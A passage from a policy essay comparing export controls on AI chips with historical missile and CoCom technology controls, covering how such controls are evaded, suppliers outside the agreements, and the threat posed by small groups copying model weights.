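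The effect of better algorithms depends on the purpose of the control. As algorithms improve, a fixed limit gets steadily worse at keeping a particular ability, such as help with designing weapons, away from a country, but it may get better at keeping that country behind the leaders. American officials have wanted both. Chinese models are much better than they were in 2022 but still about seven months behind, which can look like failure by the first standard and success by the second.

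### Problems that both kinds of control share

Sellers of both missiles and chips have offered products just under a limit, as China did with its M-11 missile and Nvidia with its A800. In both cases, governments responded by judging the product on something other than the figure the seller had kept low. Gupta and colleagues expect Chinese companies to keep using chips that fall just below each new limit. They are probably right, but the limit still has an effect because buyers of slower chips pay more for the same result.

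Buyers can evade a limit on quantity in the same way. The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have let each company in many countries import up to 1,700 H100-class chips a year without a licence. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* points out that the rule set no total for a whole country, and that smugglers can set up a shell company in days for a few thousand dollars. Fifteen such companies could have spent roughly $640 million to import 25,500 chips, about as many as it took to train GPT-4.

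Iran and North Korea have switched to buying parts just below the missile lists' specifications. Ford (2022), in *Rethinking Multilateral Controls for a Competitive World*, finds this somewhat encouraging, because he takes it as a sign that listed parts have become harder to get. He describes wider use of catch-all controls as the remedy for this evasion.

Suppliers outside the agreement are also a problem for both missile and chip controls. China sold missile technology to Pakistan without belonging to the regime, and Huawei now makes accelerators that no American ally can block directly. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* finds that U.S. allies can usually impose some controls on advanced chips, which the multilateral agreements do not cover, but often lack Washington's legal power over goods made abroad. Russia belongs to both the MTCR and the Wassenaar Arrangement,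 which decide by consensus, so it can veto an update to either control list.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests a new international body that would set limits on chip speed, memory and interconnect and update them regularly. The missile record suggests that regular updates would be difficult. Members of the Missile Technology Control Regime could not agree on a new rule for slow drones after more than two years of meetings, about as long as a generation of AI chips lasts.

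Governments have also combined export refusals with offers, as they did when Brazil joined the missile regime and kept its satellite launcher. Belfield's agreement has the same structure. So did the AI Diffusion Rule, which Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) describes as partly a source of leverage for deals with individual countries. Such offers may work better with chips. Once Brazil's engineers had learned to make guidance equipment, nobody could take the knowledge back, but a country that depends on imported chips will want the next generation too.

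That only helps with a country willing to stay dependent. The Institute for Security and Technology judges that H200 sales help Chinese companies train advanced models in the short term but don't change China's drive to replace American chips with its own.

### Argentina, India or the Soviet Union

China has little in common with Argentina in the 1980s, which depended on foreigners for money as well as parts. China can pay its own engineers, and it doesn't want anything from Washington as much as Menem wanted support for his economic reforms.

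India is a closer match for China, since it had powerful rivals and its own industry, and used foreign goods while it learned to replace them. But India could fly for years on seven imported engine stages, while China's AI companies need hundreds of thousands of chips a year, so a stockpile would run down much faster. On the other hand, Huawei can sell accelerators to every AI company in China and spend the income on better ones, while India's engine had only one customer, its own space agency.

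The nearest precedent in scale and rivalry is CoCom, the group through which the United States and its allies restricted sales of advanced technology to the Soviet bloc from 1949 to 1994. Lind and Mastanduno (2025), in *Hard Then, Harder Now*, compare CoCom with today's controls on China. They cite a 1978 estimate by the Pentagon's head of export controls that restrictions on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. He was judging his own program, and the CIA soon found that weak enforcement had let Soviet forces catch up faster than expected in military uses of integrated circuits.

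Companies in CoCom's own member countries violated its export controls. In the early 1980s, Japan's Toshiba and Norway's Kongsberg sold the Soviet Union advanced milling machines, which American analysts linked in 1987 to quieter submarine propellers. ChinaTalk's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* says this was the only evasion case that drew a strong American response, although smugglers had also supplied chips and computers that helped Soviet missile design.

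Lind and Mastanduno think the Soviet Union fell behind mainly because its economy was bad at absorbing and spreading the technology it obtained. Chinese companies are good at both, so they expect the new controls to weaken over time. They also point to allies whose trade with China exceeds any they had with the Soviet Union. Their case is persuasive about the long run, but in CoCom's time there was nothing like today's dependence on a single maker of the most advanced chipmaking machines.

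China's own history supports them. CoCom's members restricted exports to China too, and Ford notes that until 1972 their rules were stricter for China than for the Soviet Union. China still built an intercontinental missile, though it took more than 20 years.

### Small groups and great powers

Ford argues that the missile regime suits a world in which the major powers cooperate to keep technology from small hostile states, but fits poorly with rivalry among the major powers. He cites the American restriction on chips for Huawei as a better approach because it depends on the buyer as well as the product. He says China's policy of merging civilian and military industry makes such restrictions more important, because officials can no longer assume that a civilian customer will keep a chip out of military hands.

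Chip controls can almost certainly stop a terrorist group from training a leading model, because no such group could buy, house and power 25,000 accelerators unnoticed. But a group that can copy an existing model doesn't need to train one, and export controls will not reliably stop it from getting the nine chips needed to run the copy. Similarly, the Houthis did not need to develop their own ballistic missile because Iran supplied them.

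Guarding the weights therefore matters more than counting chips when the threat is a small group. This is why Hendrycks and colleagues pair their chip controls with better security at AI companies. Large-scale use is a partial exception. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* argues that someone who wanted to automate forbidden AI research would usually need both unmonitored chips and the weights of a capable model, so a government could stop the work by denying either one.

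Diplomacy is also easier when the target is small. The United States and the Soviet Union drafted the Non-Proliferation Treaty together during the Cold War because neither wanted more countries to have the bomb. The United States and China could have a similar interest in keeping dangerous models from terrorists, and an agreement with that aim could cover Huawei's chips as well as Nvidia's. Controls aimed at China exclude the second most important supplier by design. Belfield expects any AI agency to begin with American allies only, partly because China objects to the existing chip controls.
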